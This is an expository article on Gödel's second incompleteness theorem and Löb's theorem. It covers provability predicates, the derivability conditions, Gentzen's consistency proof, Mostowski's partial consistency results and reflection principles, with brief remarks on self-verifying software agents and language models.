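# Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Löb's theorem and whether a system can certify its own soundness

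## Formal systems, consistency and soundness

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem are results in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published the first in 1931, and Martin Löb, of the University of Leeds, published the second in 1955. Both bear on how much to trust a system's statement, or even its proof, that it is reliable. Logicians first raised this question about the axioms of arithmetic, but it also arises for programs that check mathematical proofs, software agents that build or rewrite other agents, and trained language models that answer questions about their own accuracy.

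"Self-certification" can mean three things. A system may simply assert that its answers are correct, which carries little information because an unreliable system can produce the same sentence just as easily. It may instead prove, in its own language and from its own axioms, that it is free of contradiction. However, the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out that a system with contradictory axioms proves every sentence it can express, including its own consistency, so an outsider who doubted the system would learn nothing from such a proof. Or the system may produce a proof that someone else checks, using a checker and axioms they already accept. Trust then depends on the checker and those axioms, and it hardly matters who or what found the proof. Gödel's and Löb's theorems are about proofs that a system gives, in its own terms, of claims about itself.

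### A toy system and Peano arithmetic

A formal system, or theory, consists of a fixed language, axioms that a program can list, and mechanical rules of proof. A very small one will do as an example. Its language has the signs I, + and =, and its only axiom is

I + I = II

One rule allows adding one stroke each to the first and last groups, and the other allows adding one stroke each to the second and last groups. From the axiom I + I = II, the first rule gives II + I = III, and the second rule then gives II + II = IIII. These three lines are a proof of the last one. If each group of strokes stands for a number, every provable string is a correct addition, because the axiom is correct and each rule turns a correct addition into another correct addition.

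The string I + I = III has no proof in this system because the axiom has as many strokes to the left of the equals sign as to the right, and both rules preserve this equality. This argument is about the system but can't be written in it, since the system's strings express only sums. A theory needs a richer language to prove anything about its own proofs.

Peano arithmetic (PA) has one. Its language contains 0, a sign for "the next number", addition, multiplication and the usual logical vocabulary ("not", "if … then", "for all"). A few axioms fix how the next-number operation, addition and multiplication behave. The rest come from the scheme of induction, which supplies one axiom for every formula φ:

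φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x+1)) → ∀x φ(x)

In words, if 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then all numbers have it. PA thus has infinitely many axioms, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes that checking whether a given sentence is one of them is a routine mechanical task. Far stronger theories exist, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for all ordinary mathematics. The two theorems hold for both PA and ZFC.

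A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a program can check whether a given list is a proof. Gödel (1931) begins *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems* by observing that proofs in formalized mathematics follow "a few mechanical rules". A program can also generate every proof in PA one after another. If a sentence has a proof, the program will eventually reach it. If the sentence has none, the search runs forever without establishing that it is unprovable.

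### Consistency, soundness and completeness

For a theory T, "T proves P", written T ⊢ P, means that a proof of P from T's axioms exists, whether or not anyone has found one.

T is *consistent* if it does not prove both P and not-P for any sentence P. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so T is consistent exactly when there is at least one sentence it does not prove. T is *sound* if everything it proves is true, which for a theory of arithmetic means true of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. T is *complete* if it proves either P or not-P for every sentence P of its language.

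A sound theory is consistent, since P and not-P cannot both be true, but a consistent theory need not be sound. If we keep the toy system's two rules but replace its axiom with I + I = III, every provable string has exactly one stroke too many on the right and is therefore false. The provable strings still do not contradict each other, because they give each pair of numbers only one sum. The toy language has no sign for "not", so consistency here can only mean that some strings are unprovable, and many are. A program that checks proofs would correctly accept every valid proof in the altered system, because it checks whether a conclusion follows from the axioms, not whether the axioms are true.

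Some useful theories are complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, which Mojżesz Presburger proved complete in 1929, and the elementary theory of the real numbers, which Alfred Tarski proved complete. PA is incomplete. Gödel's *first* incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, shows that every consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic has some sentence in its language that it neither proves nor refutes. Adding axioms doesn't change this as long as the theory stays consistent and a program can still list its axioms.

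### How arithmetic expresses facts about proofs

PA's sentences are about numbers, and proofs are lists of formulas. Gödel connected the two by giving every sign, formula and proof a code number. In his introduction to the English translation of Gödel's paper, R. B. Braithwaite compares this coding to Descartes's use of coordinates, which turned theorems about points into theorems about numbers.

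The method uses prime factors. Suppose that, in the toy system, I has the number 1, + has 2 and = has 3. The string I + I = II then becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 1. These become the exponents of the first six primes:

2¹ · 3² · 5¹ · 7³ · 11¹ · 13¹ = 4,414,410

Every whole number greater than 1 factors into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover a string from its code number. A proof is a sequence of strings, and it can be coded the same way, with the strings' code numbers as exponents. The resulting numbers are very large, but they are ordinary whole numbers. The details of the coding don't matter as long as a machine can translate in both directions.

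Whether the number n codes a proof of the sentence with code number m is now a question about two numbers, and a computation settles it. PA can express this relation by a formula, and it has the strength to follow the computation: whenever n does code such a proof, PA proves that it does, and whenever n does not, PA proves that it does not. From this formula logicians build the provability predicate, □P, which states that *some* number codes a proof of P. (Strictly speaking, □P contains the code number of P and not P itself.) The box always belongs to a particular theory, here T. Let ⊥ be a sentence that logic alone refutes, such as "0 is not equal to 0". The consistency of T then becomes a sentence of arithmetic:

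Con(T) = ¬□⊥

It states that no number codes a proof of ⊥ in T.

Soundness does not fit into a single sentence in this way. Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic holds of exactly the code numbers of the true sentences, so arithmetic cannot express "everything T proves is true" outright. It can express the claim one sentence at a time, by the *reflection statement* for P:

□P → P

The reflection principle for a theory T and a sentence P states that if T proves P, then P. If T proved this for every P, it would in effect prove its own soundness, one sentence at a time.

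### The derivability conditions and the diagonal lemma

Both theorems follow from three properties of □, the derivability conditions, together with a device for self-reference.

1. If T ⊢ P, then T ⊢ □P. When T proves something, T also proves that it is provable.
2. T ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). T proves that a proof of "if P then Q" and a proof of P together yield a proof of Q.
3. T ⊢ □P → □□P. T proves that whatever is provable is provably provable.

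For PA, the first condition follows from the coding. If P has a proof, that proof has a specific code number, and PA can verify by calculation that the number codes a proof of P. The second holds because joining the proofs of P and P → Q and adding Q as a last line gives a proof of Q, and this manipulation is simple enough for PA to describe. The third is laborious because it requires carrying out the argument for the first condition inside PA. *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates that this takes about a dozen pages.

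David Hilbert and Paul Bernays stated a more cumbersome set of conditions in 1939. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, adopted four of them and added a fifth, which is condition 3 above. The short list now in use is a simplified version of his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the conditions in the order used here, but some authors swap the last two.

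None of the three conditions lets T pass from □P to P. If T is sound and proves □P, then □P is true, so T proves P. But this argument is made outside T and assumes that T is sound, and it does not prove the reflection statement in T.

The device for self-reference is the diagonal lemma. Let A(x) be any formula with one free variable, in other words any property of numbers that the language can express. The lemma states that there is a sentence D such that

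T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝)

where ⌜D⌝ is the numeral for D's own code number. The construction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* sets it out, needs only substitution. Putting a numeral in place of a variable is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic can express its effect on code numbers. Let B(x) be the formula "if you put the numeral for x into the formula whose code is x, the code of the resulting sentence has property A". B(x) has a code number too; call it k. Now put the numeral for k into B(x), and call the result D. By its construction, D attributes property A to the code of the sentence that comes from putting the numeral for k into formula number k, and that sentence is D.

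The lemma yields the Gödel sentence G, for which T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, when the property is "is not provable in T". When the property is "is provable in T", it yields a sentence H for which T ⊢ H ↔ □H. In each case the lemma gives only an equivalence that T can prove, and the proofs of the two theorems need nothing more. This is weaker than the common description of G among logicians as a sentence stating its own unprovability.

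### The two theorems

In the 1920s Hilbert proposed to put all of mathematics into axiomatic form and then prove the axioms consistent by what he called finitary methods, meaning concrete reasoning about finite strings of signs (*Hilbert's Program*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He hoped to justify mathematics about infinite objects using a part of mathematics that nobody disputed. *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (Zach 2026) describes the primary aim as establishing the consistency of classical mathematics by finitary means alone.

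**Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.** Let T be a consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, with enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma and the three derivability conditions. Then T does not prove its own consistency:

T ⊬ Con(T)

PA has enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply, and so does every stronger theory of this kind. Weisstein's *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* states that such a system proves its own consistency if and only if it is inconsistent. The "if" direction holds because an inconsistent theory proves everything. The theorem concerns only what can be derived in T. It does not rule out a convincing proof of T's consistency by other means, and mathematicians have such proofs for many theories.

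The theorem also gives an example, in full arithmetic, of a theory that is consistent but unsound. If PA is consistent, adding the false axiom ¬Con(PA) produces such a theory. If the enlarged theory were inconsistent, PA would refute the new axiom and so prove Con(PA), which the theorem rules out. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent, yet it proves that some number codes a proof of ⊥ in PA, while also proving of each particular number that it does not code one. Since any proof in PA is also a proof in the enlarged theory, the enlarged theory proves its own inconsistency. Gödel remarked on the existence of such systems at the end of his 1931 paper. The opposite error is also possible, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that states its own consistency.

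A mathematician who accepts PA as sound also accepts that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. In a 1951 lecture quoted in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, Gödel observed that nobody can consistently claim to see with mathematical certainty that certain axioms and rules are all correct and also believe that they contain all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms and rules are correct also sees that they are consistent, and their consistency is a mathematical fact that they cannot prove.

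**Löb's theorem.** Let T have enough arithmetic, as before. If T proves the reflection statement for a sentence P, then T proves P:

if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P

The converse is trivial, because a theory that proves P also proves "if Q, then P" for every sentence Q. T therefore proves the reflection statement □P → P exactly when it proves P. All theorems of PA are true, so if T is PA, every instance of □P → P is true, but PA proves only the instances for which it also proves P.

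Löb was answering a question the logician Leon Henkin posed in 1952 about a sentence H that is equivalent in T to its own provability. By this equivalence, T proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem T also proves H.

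## Peano arithmetic and the statement that it is consistent

We can show from outside PA that if PA is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G. Suppose PA did prove G. Then, by the first derivability condition, it would also prove □G. But G is equivalent in PA to ¬□G, so PA would prove both □G and ¬□G. The second incompleteness theorem comes from carrying out this short argument inside PA.

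### The proof, line by line

PA proves each of the following sentences.

1. G → (□G → ⊥). The diagonal lemma gives G → ¬□G, and ¬□G means the same as □G → ⊥.
2. □(G → (□G → ⊥)), from line 1 by condition 1.
3. □G → □(□G → ⊥), from line 2 by condition 2.
4. □G → (□□G → □⊥), from line 3 by condition 2 again.
5. □G → □□G, which is condition 3.
6. □G → □⊥, from lines 4 and 5.
7. ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, which is line 6 turned around.
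8. Con(PA) → G, because Con(PA) is ¬□⊥ and the diagonal lemma gives ¬□G → G.

Suppose that PA proved Con(PA). Line 8 would give G, condition 1 would then give □G, and the diagonal lemma would give ¬□G. PA would therefore be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). Anyone who had a derivation of Con(PA) could follow these steps to extend it to a derivation of a contradiction.

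PA also proves the converse of line 8, G → Con(PA). It proves that a contradiction would make every sentence provable, so it proves □⊥ → □G, and the converse follows from this. G and Con(PA) are therefore equivalent in PA. Raatikainen, in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, concludes that we have exactly as much reason to believe a theory's Gödel sentence as to believe that the theory is consistent. His example is ML, a system that the philosopher W. V. Quine published in 1940 in a book that ends by proving Gödel's theorem for it. Rosser later showed that ML was inconsistent, so ML proved its Gödel sentence, which was therefore false.

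PA can also prove the theorem about itself. Applying conditions 1 and 2 to line 8 gives □Con(PA) → □G, and line 6 then gives

PA ⊢ □Con(PA) → □⊥

De Jongh (2006) states in *The Incompleteness Theorems, their content and their meaning* that if it is provable that the theory is consistent, then the theory is inconsistent.

Gödel only sketched the argument in 1931 and never wrote out the details because, according to de Jongh, everybody believed the result without them. Hilbert and Bernays published the first detailed proof, as *A note on derivability conditions* (2019) records. Although condition 3 resembles condition 1, *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021), which carries out the proof in a proof assistant, points out that it does not follow from condition 1. The proof of condition 3 within PA can assume only that P has a proof, with no particular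 number to calculate with.

### What the proof assumes

For a theory T in general, the argument needs five things:

- A program can list T's axioms, so that arithmetic can express "n codes a proof of P in T".
- T has enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma.
- □ satisfies the three derivability conditions in T.
- Con(T) is the sentence ¬□⊥, built from that same □.
- T is consistent.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem does not assume soundness, so it also covers consistent theories that prove false statements. Some weak theories prove their own consistency, because they don't satisfy one of the theorem's other assumptions.

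Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which is roughly PA without induction, shows how much the derivability conditions require. The diagonal lemma holds for Q, but *The Unprovability of Consistency* notes that Q does not prove line 7, so the argument above fails for Q. Q still does not prove its own consistency statement, but showing this takes a different proof. The logician Georg Kreisel thought this result had no philosophical interest because, in his view, the usual sentence does not express consistency in so weak a theory. *On a Theorem by Bezboruah & Shepherdson* (2026) questions why a sentence's meaning should depend on the theory in which one tries to prove it.

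Whether a theory can prove its own consistency statement also depends on the choice of □. In 1960 Solomon Feferman described the axioms of a theory by an unusual formula that holds of exactly the numbers that code them, and the theory proves the consistency statement built from this formula. The formula counts something as an axiom only if the axioms listed up to that point are jointly consistent. If the theory is consistent, this condition excludes nothing, but it makes consistency true almost by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Did the Incompleteness Theorems Refute Hilbert's Program?* concludes that the second theorem, unlike the first, depends on what the unprovable sentence means. The usual test of a □ is whether the theory proves the derivability conditions for it.

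A formula can satisfy the three derivability conditions without expressing provability. An exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* is to show that the formula "x codes a sentence" satisfies all three. With this formula as □, the theorem shows only that a consistent theory does not prove that ⊥ is not a sentence, which is unsurprising because ⊥ is a sentence. The standard □ does express provability, because it is constructed so that □P is true exactly when P has a proof.

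### What a theory's proof about itself is worth

For a theory that meets the first four assumptions, there are four conceivable combinations, and only two of them can occur.

| | T proves Con(T) | T does not prove Con(T) |
|---|---|---|
| **T is consistent** | Impossible, by the second theorem | Always the case. Examples, if PA is consistent: PA and PA + ¬Con(PA) |
| **T is inconsistent** | Always the case, because T proves every sentence. Example: Quine's ML of 1940 | Impossible |

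A proof of Con(T) in T therefore shows that T is inconsistent. If no such proof exists, T is consistent, but searching can't confirm that none exists, because a search through all proofs never ends. A long search that finds no proof of Con(T) is about as strong evidence of consistency as a long search that finds no contradiction, because anyone who found one could quickly derive the other.

A theory's proof of its own inconsistency is harder to interpret. Every inconsistent theory T proves ¬Con(T), but so do some consistent ones, such as PA + ¬Con(PA) if PA is consistent. That theory then proves that a contradiction can be derived from its axioms, although no such derivation exists.

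Such a theory can avoid contradicting itself because PA has models other than the ordinary numbers, where a model is a structure in which all the axioms hold. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, gives the standard construction. It adds to PA a new constant c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finitely many of these new axioms hold if c is a large enough ordinary number. By the compactness theorem, a theory has a model if every finite part of it does. The extended theory therefore has a model, and in it c is larger than every ordinary number. Logicians call such elements nonstandard. In a model of PA + ¬Con(PA), any element that satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1" is nonstandard. It corresponds to no finite list of formulas, so PA remains consistent.

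A theory is *1-consistent* if, whenever it proves that some number has a property that a computation can check, some ordinary number has that property. PA is 1-consistent because it is sound, but PA + ¬Con(PA) is not 1-consistent. A 1-consistent theory never proves its own inconsistency, because that statement would then be true and the theory would be inconsistent. Relying on this requires already knowing that the theory is 1-consistent, which is a stronger condition than consistency. The safest evidence that a theory is inconsistent is a contradiction written out in full, because anyone can check it without trusting the theory. These results don't apply directly to a language model's statements about its own soundness, since those statements are not theorems of a theory that meets the required assumptions.

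### Kreisel's remark and what the theorem takes away

Even if PA proved Con(PA), the proof would not reassure someone who doubted PA's consistency, since an inconsistent PA would prove Con(PA) too. This remark, which logicians associate with Kreisel, suggests that the second incompleteness theorem rules out only a proof that would have been worthless as evidence of consistency.

The remark is right about a person who doubts all of PA equally. But a proof is finite, so a proof of Con(PA) would use only finitely many instances of induction. Someone might trust induction for simple properties of numbers but hesitate over formulas with long strings of "for all" and "there is". If the proof used only the simple instances, it would give that person a good reason to trust the rest. The theorem rules out this kind of proof too, because whatever follows from part of PA also follows from PA.

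Hilbert hoped to prove in a weak, undisputed theory that a much stronger theory is consistent. *The Unprovability of Consistency* attributes the importance of the second incompleteness theorem to its consequences for this hope. If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove Con(ZFC), so neither does PA or any other theory whose theorems ZFC also proves. A theory stronger than ZFC may prove Con(ZFC), but this would hardly reassure anyone who already doubted ZFC.

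Artemov objects to dismissing such proofs as circular. In his account, establishing the consistency of T within T means giving an ordinary mathematical argument that T is consistent, and then formalizing that argument in T to check that it uses no outside assumptions. The argument has to persuade by its content, and the formalization only shows what it relies on. This fairly describes what Hilbert wanted, but it also means that someone who rejects the assumptions gains nothing from the formalization.

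Whether the theorem ended Hilbert's program depends on what counts as finitary. In 1931 Gödel allowed that there might be finitary arguments that cannot be formalized in the system. Kripke (2021) writes in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* that most logicians thought finitary methods were too weak to produce such arguments. Raatikainen likewise holds that the theorems refute the program in its original form, provided that an algorithm can list the axioms of finitary mathematics.

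Kripke adds that Hilbert's approach would have failed by its own standards, and his argument uses no Gödel sentence. Hilbert's school wanted to replace each "there is" in a proof by a specific number, found by trial and correction. Besides consistency, this would have shown that, given a proof of "for every x there is a y such that A(x, y)", where A is checkable by computation, and any number m, there is a proof of A(m, n) for some n. Suppose a theory proved this general claim. The claim itself has the form "for every x there is a y", so it applies to its own proof. Kripke takes m to be the code number of that proof. The claim then supplies a proof of one of its own instances. The instance mentions a number n, and, if the theory is 1-consistent, n must itself code a proof of another such instance. Since a proof's code number is larger than any number the proof mentions, repeating the step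 gives ever smaller code numbers without end, which is impossible. A 1-consistent theory therefore cannot prove the claim.

### Gentzen's proof

A very short proof shows that PA is consistent. Its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules preserve truth, so it can't prove 0 = 1, which is false. Set theory can formalize this argument, but PA can't, because by Tarski's theorem arithmetic cannot define truth for all its own sentences. In 1936 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen published a proof that doesn't use truth and has only one step that PA can't formalize.

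Ordinals extend counting beyond the finite numbers. For example, pairs of natural numbers can be ordered by the first number and, if those are equal, by the second. From (3, 0) one may step down to (2, 1,000,000), and from there at most a million steps remain before the first number has to drop again. Every descent from (3, 0) ends, but there is no bound on its length at the start. Logicians write the length of this ordering as ω², where ω is the length of the natural numbers in their usual order. Powers of ω whose exponents also contain ω give longer orderings, and ε₀ is the limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Each ordinal below ε₀ has a finite notation, and a program can decide which of two notations stands for the larger ordinal.

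Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every derivation in PA and gave a mechanical procedure that would turn any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, repeating the procedure would produce an infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀. Induction up to ε₀ rules this out, so PA is consistent.

Gentzen's ordinal assignment and reduction procedure need only elementary manipulation of finite strings, which PA can formalize. By the second theorem, PA does not prove the remaining step, induction up to ε₀, although it does prove induction up to each fixed ordinal below ε₀. Kripke reports that Gödel and Kreisel seem to have regarded induction up to any such smaller ordinal as finitary, but not induction up to ε₀. On that view, Gentzen's proof falls just short of Hilbert's finitary standard.

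Gentzen's consistency proof uses induction along a longer ordering than PA can handle, but only for simple, checkable properties, whereas PA allows induction for formulas of any complexity. Neither set of assumptions therefore includes the other. Detlefsen (1979), in *On Interpreting Gödel's Second Theorem*, uses such proofs against the common claim, which he finds in Evert Beth and Paul Cohen, that a consistency proof always needs methods more powerful than those of the theory itself. He also cites a relative consistency proof by Gödel and Gentzen, which shows that PA is consistent if intuitionistic arithmetic is. Intuitionistic arithmetic has the same axioms as PA, but its logic does not assume "P or not-P".

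Someone who doubts PA may well doubt induction up to ε₀ too, so Gentzen's proof may add little confidence. De Jongh thinks that consistency proofs cannot normally make us more confident in a theory, but he values Gentzen's for the insight it gives into arithmetic. Kripke points out that proofs of this kind also establish 1-consistency, so on Gentzen's assumptions PA does not prove its own inconsistency.

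### Why proofs about every finite part do not add up

Without any help from ε₀, PA proves a great deal about its own consistency. Put its axioms in a fixed order and let PAₙ be the theory with only the first n of them. In 1952 Andrzej Mostowski showed that for every n

PA ⊢ Con(PAₙ)

The proof adapts the short argument from truth. For any fixed limit on how many times "for all" and "there is" alternate, arithmetic can define truth for the sentences within that limit. The finitely many axioms of PAₙ fall within some such limit. PA proves that a derivation from them never needs formulas beyond a fixed complexity, that the axioms are true by the limited definition, and that the rules preserve this kind of truth. Since 0 = 1 is not true, PAₙ does not prove it. As n grows, the argument needs induction for increasingly complicated formulas.

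PA also proves, for each n, that no derivation of a contradiction has n symbols or fewer. Brute-force checking would take exponentially many steps in n, but according to *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020), Pavel Pudlák showed that for many natural theories the length of the shortest proofs of such statements grows only polynomially.

Any derivation of a contradiction in PA would use only finitely many axioms, so it could be carried out in some PAₙ. PA proves each PAₙ consistent, so someone who trusts PA can conclude that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove this, because it has only a separate proof for each n. A single proof covering all n would also use finitely many axioms, so it would belong to some PAₖ with enough arithmetic for the second theorem to apply. PAₖ would then prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out for a consistent system.

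The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) shows that proving Con(PAₙ) for each n, where PAₙ is the first n axioms of PA, is different from proving Con(PA). The theory contains PA, so it proves Con(PAₙ) for every ordinary n, but it also proves that PA is inconsistent. These theorems are consistent with each other. In a model of the theory, the supposed derivation of 0 = 1 uses axioms whose position in the list is a nonstandard number, and Con(PAₙ) for an ordinary n only rules out derivations from the first n axioms.

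Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, notes that PA proves "for every n, Con(PAₙ) is provable". PA cannot conclude from this that Con(PAₙ) holds for every n. To get from "Con(PAₙ) is provable" to Con(PAₙ), it would need the reflection statement, which it does not prove for all n at once.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, shows how little such a survey establishes. Let A(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". PA proves that, for every n, A(n) is provable, by considering two cases. If n does not code such a proof, the calculation that shows this is a proof of A(n). If n does code one, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). A doubter is worried about the second case, where A(n) is provable but false.

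Detlefsen draws a more favourable conclusion from Mostowski's result. He argues that people accept an instance of induction because of its form, so their doubts about PA as a whole already apply to some finite set of its axioms. The consistency of that finite set is then as doubtful as the consistency of PA, yet PA proves it from finitely many axioms. So Con(PA) is no more doubtful than those axioms, and a proof of PA's consistency does not have to start from something more doubtful than everything used inside PA. But the proof he offers against Beth and Cohen assumes Con(PA) and repeats it as the conclusion, and he concedes that such a proof is trivial.

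Artemov goes further and maintains that PA proves its own consistency in a form that the second theorem does not cover. His *selector proof* of a family of statements A(n) consists of a program that, given n, outputs a PA-proof of A(n), together with a PA-proof that the program always succeeds. If a selector proof of consistency drew the axioms for all its outputs from one finite part of PA, PA could turn it into a proof of Con(PA), because PA proves that the theorems of each finite part are true. The second theorem therefore rules out selector proofs of consistency with this restriction. Artemov uses Mostowski's argument to build a selector proof whose outputs need ever more axioms. He argues that it establishes consistency as Hilbert understood it, as a claim about each actual derivation, and that it removes a supposed barrier to self-verifying proof software and AI.

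Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem, and his construction does not yield a PA-proof of Con(PA). Having a proof in selector form also does little by itself to support consistency, because Weaver's two cases already describe a selector proof that would work equally well if PA were inconsistent. Its program checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1, outputs the calculation if it does not, and otherwise extends that proof of 0 = 1 to a proof of A(n). Artemov therefore has to reply that the argument behind his own program is persuasive in its own right. That argument relies on the truth of the axioms in each finite part of PA, which PA establishes with further instances of induction, and a person who doubts induction for complicated formulas will doubt those instances too.

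## A theory that tries to prove its own proofs can be trusted: Löb's theorem

Henkin asked whether T proves H, the sentence equivalent in T to its own provability. The simple argument that settles the Gödel sentence does not help, because H is true if T proves it and false if T does not, and neither outcome involves a contradiction.

Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula is used for provability, as Halbach and Visser (2014) recount in *The Henkin Sentence*. He accepted any formula that T proves of exactly the code numbers of its theorems. This can include "x is provable and x is not q", where q is the code of the sentence formed by putting q for x in that formula. The sentence contains the clause "q is not q", so T refutes it, and excluding it from the provable sentences changes nothing. If the formula is "x is provable or x is q", with q chosen in the same way,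 T proves the resulting sentence because it contains "q is q". Henkin had suggested both examples, but in a review he objected that "provable or equal to q" expresses a different property from "provable", even if exactly the same sentences have it. He wanted an answer for the standard formula.

Löb showed in 1955 that T proves H. An earlier version of his paper dealt only with Henkin's sentence. Henkin, who later confirmed to Visser that he was the paper's referee, suggested the general theorem.

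### Two proofs

Suppose that T proves □P → P. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L that is equivalent in T to "if L is provable, then P". T then proves each of the following.

1. L ↔ (□L → P), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), from line 1 by condition 1.
3. □L → □(□L → P), from line 2 by condition 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 3 by condition 2.
5. □L → □□L, which is condition 3.
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
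7. □P → P, by assumption.
8. □L → P, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, from lines 1 and 8.
10. □L, from line 9 by condition 1.
11. P, from lines 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any sentence P. The assumption enters only at line 7, and four lines later T has proved P.

Löb pointed out that the same reasoning produces a paradox in ordinary language. We can suppose that the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A" is true. Then A follows. So if the sentence is true, A is true, which is what the sentence claims. The sentence is therefore true, and so is A, whatever A may be. Arithmetic avoids this paradox because it cannot define truth. With "provable" in place of "true", the argument fails at line 7 unless T proves the reflection statement.

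A shorter proof uses Gödel's second theorem. Suppose that T proves □P → P but does not prove P.

1. T + ¬P is consistent, because a contradiction derived from ¬P would amount to a proof of P in T.
2. T + ¬P proves ¬□P, which T can show to be equivalent to Con(T + ¬P) by the reasoning of line 1.
3. T + ¬P is therefore a consistent theory that proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

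Conversely, Löb's theorem implies Gödel's second theorem. When P is ⊥, the reflection statement □P → P is another way of writing Con(T), so by Löb's theorem, if T proves Con(T), it proves ⊥. Gödel had remarked in 1933 that no consistent theory containing arithmetic can prove □P → P for all P, since the case P = ⊥ would give its consistency. Löb's theorem goes further, because it shows that the theory cannot prove □P → P for any P that it does not already prove.

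T can carry out Löb's argument about itself, and so proves □(□P → P) → □P. In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that this formula, together with the basic rules for □, yields every general law of provability that a theory such as PA can prove. As a result, both famous examples of self-referential sentences have equivalents that don't refer to themselves. In T, any sentence equivalent to its own provability is equivalent to 0 = 0, and any sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is equivalent to Con(T).

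### A program that never halts

Let X be a program that tests the even numbers from 4 upward and halts at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Let P be the sentence "X never halts". Suppose T proved □P → P before anyone had found a proof of P. The eleven lines above would turn this result into a proof that X never halts, even though the result seems to mean only that a proof of P could be trusted. None of those lines mentions primes or anything else about X.

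The same proof would work for a program that halts at its first step. A theory that proved the reflection statement for every program would therefore prove that every program runs forever. It would be inconsistent, because the steps of any halting run can be written out in the theory as a proof that the program halts.

Yet the reflection statement for P is true if T is consistent. If X halted, T could prove that it does, so a proof of P would make T inconsistent. T can follow this argument too, so it proves

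Con(T) → (□P → P)

For claims that all numbers have some easily checkable property, adding reflection to T amounts to adding its consistency statement, Con(T). Łełyk and Nicolai (2023) note in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* that even a very weak theory proves the two equivalent.

Anyone can still use a proof they have. For each particular number n, T proves "if n codes a proof of P, then P". If n does code one, T proves P, and if it does not, a calculation shows that it does not. But T cannot prove the single statement covering every n unless it proves P.

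### Reflection as an axiom

If T cannot prove its reflection statements, one might add them as axioms. Whether this is safe depends on which theory the new axioms are about.

Suppose the added reflection statements are about the enlarged theory itself. Using a construction like the diagonal lemma, we can define a theory T* whose axioms are those of T together with □*P → P for every sentence P, where □* means provability in T*. T* then proves all its own reflection statements, so by Löb's theorem it proves every sentence and is inconsistent. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) derives the same collapse in standard logics of knowledge, which have "what is known is true" as an axiom, and proposes weaker logics that block it.

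If the new axioms are instead □P → P, with □ still meaning provability in the old T, Löb's theorem does not apply. The enlarged theory, T₁, proves reflection for T but not for itself. If T is sound, every new axiom is true, so T₁ is sound as well.

Even if T is consistent, adding its reflection statements can produce a contradiction. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, so adding its reflection statement for ⊥ makes it inconsistent. Adding reflection for an old theory is safe only if the old theory is trustworthy, and adding the axiom cannot establish that in either the old theory or the new one.

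### What each step upward gains

The safe way of adding reflection can be repeated. Let R(0) be PA, let R(1) be PA plus reflection for PA, let R(2) be R(1) plus reflection for R(1), and so on. Each theory after R(0) proves the consistency of the one before it. If PA is sound, so is every theory in the sequence.

Even the first step gives more than Con(PA). The reflection statement for □⊥ is □□⊥ → □⊥, and the one for ⊥ is □⊥ → ⊥. Together they imply ¬□□⊥, so R(1) also proves that PA does not prove its own inconsistency.

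A stronger version, *uniform reflection*, covers formulas with a variable:

∀x(□φ(x) → φ(x))

Here □φ(x) means that PA proves the sentence obtained by putting the numeral for x into φ. Uniform reflection turns "each instance is provable" into "all instances hold". This step was missing from Mostowski's result about the finite parts of PA. With it, the separate consistency proofs together imply Con(PA).

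*The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* (Nicolai and Piazza, 2018) gives two measures of the strength of uniform reflection, both from work by Kreisel and Azriel Lévy. One concerns elementary arithmetic (EA), a weak theory that allows induction only for simple, checkable properties. Adding uniform reflection for EA to EA gives full induction, and hence PA. For any property φ and any number m, pure logic can derive φ(m) from "φ(0)" and "φ(x) always implies φ(x+1)" in m steps. EA can prove that such a derivation exists for every m, and uniform reflection then gives the conclusion for all m at once, which is induction for φ.

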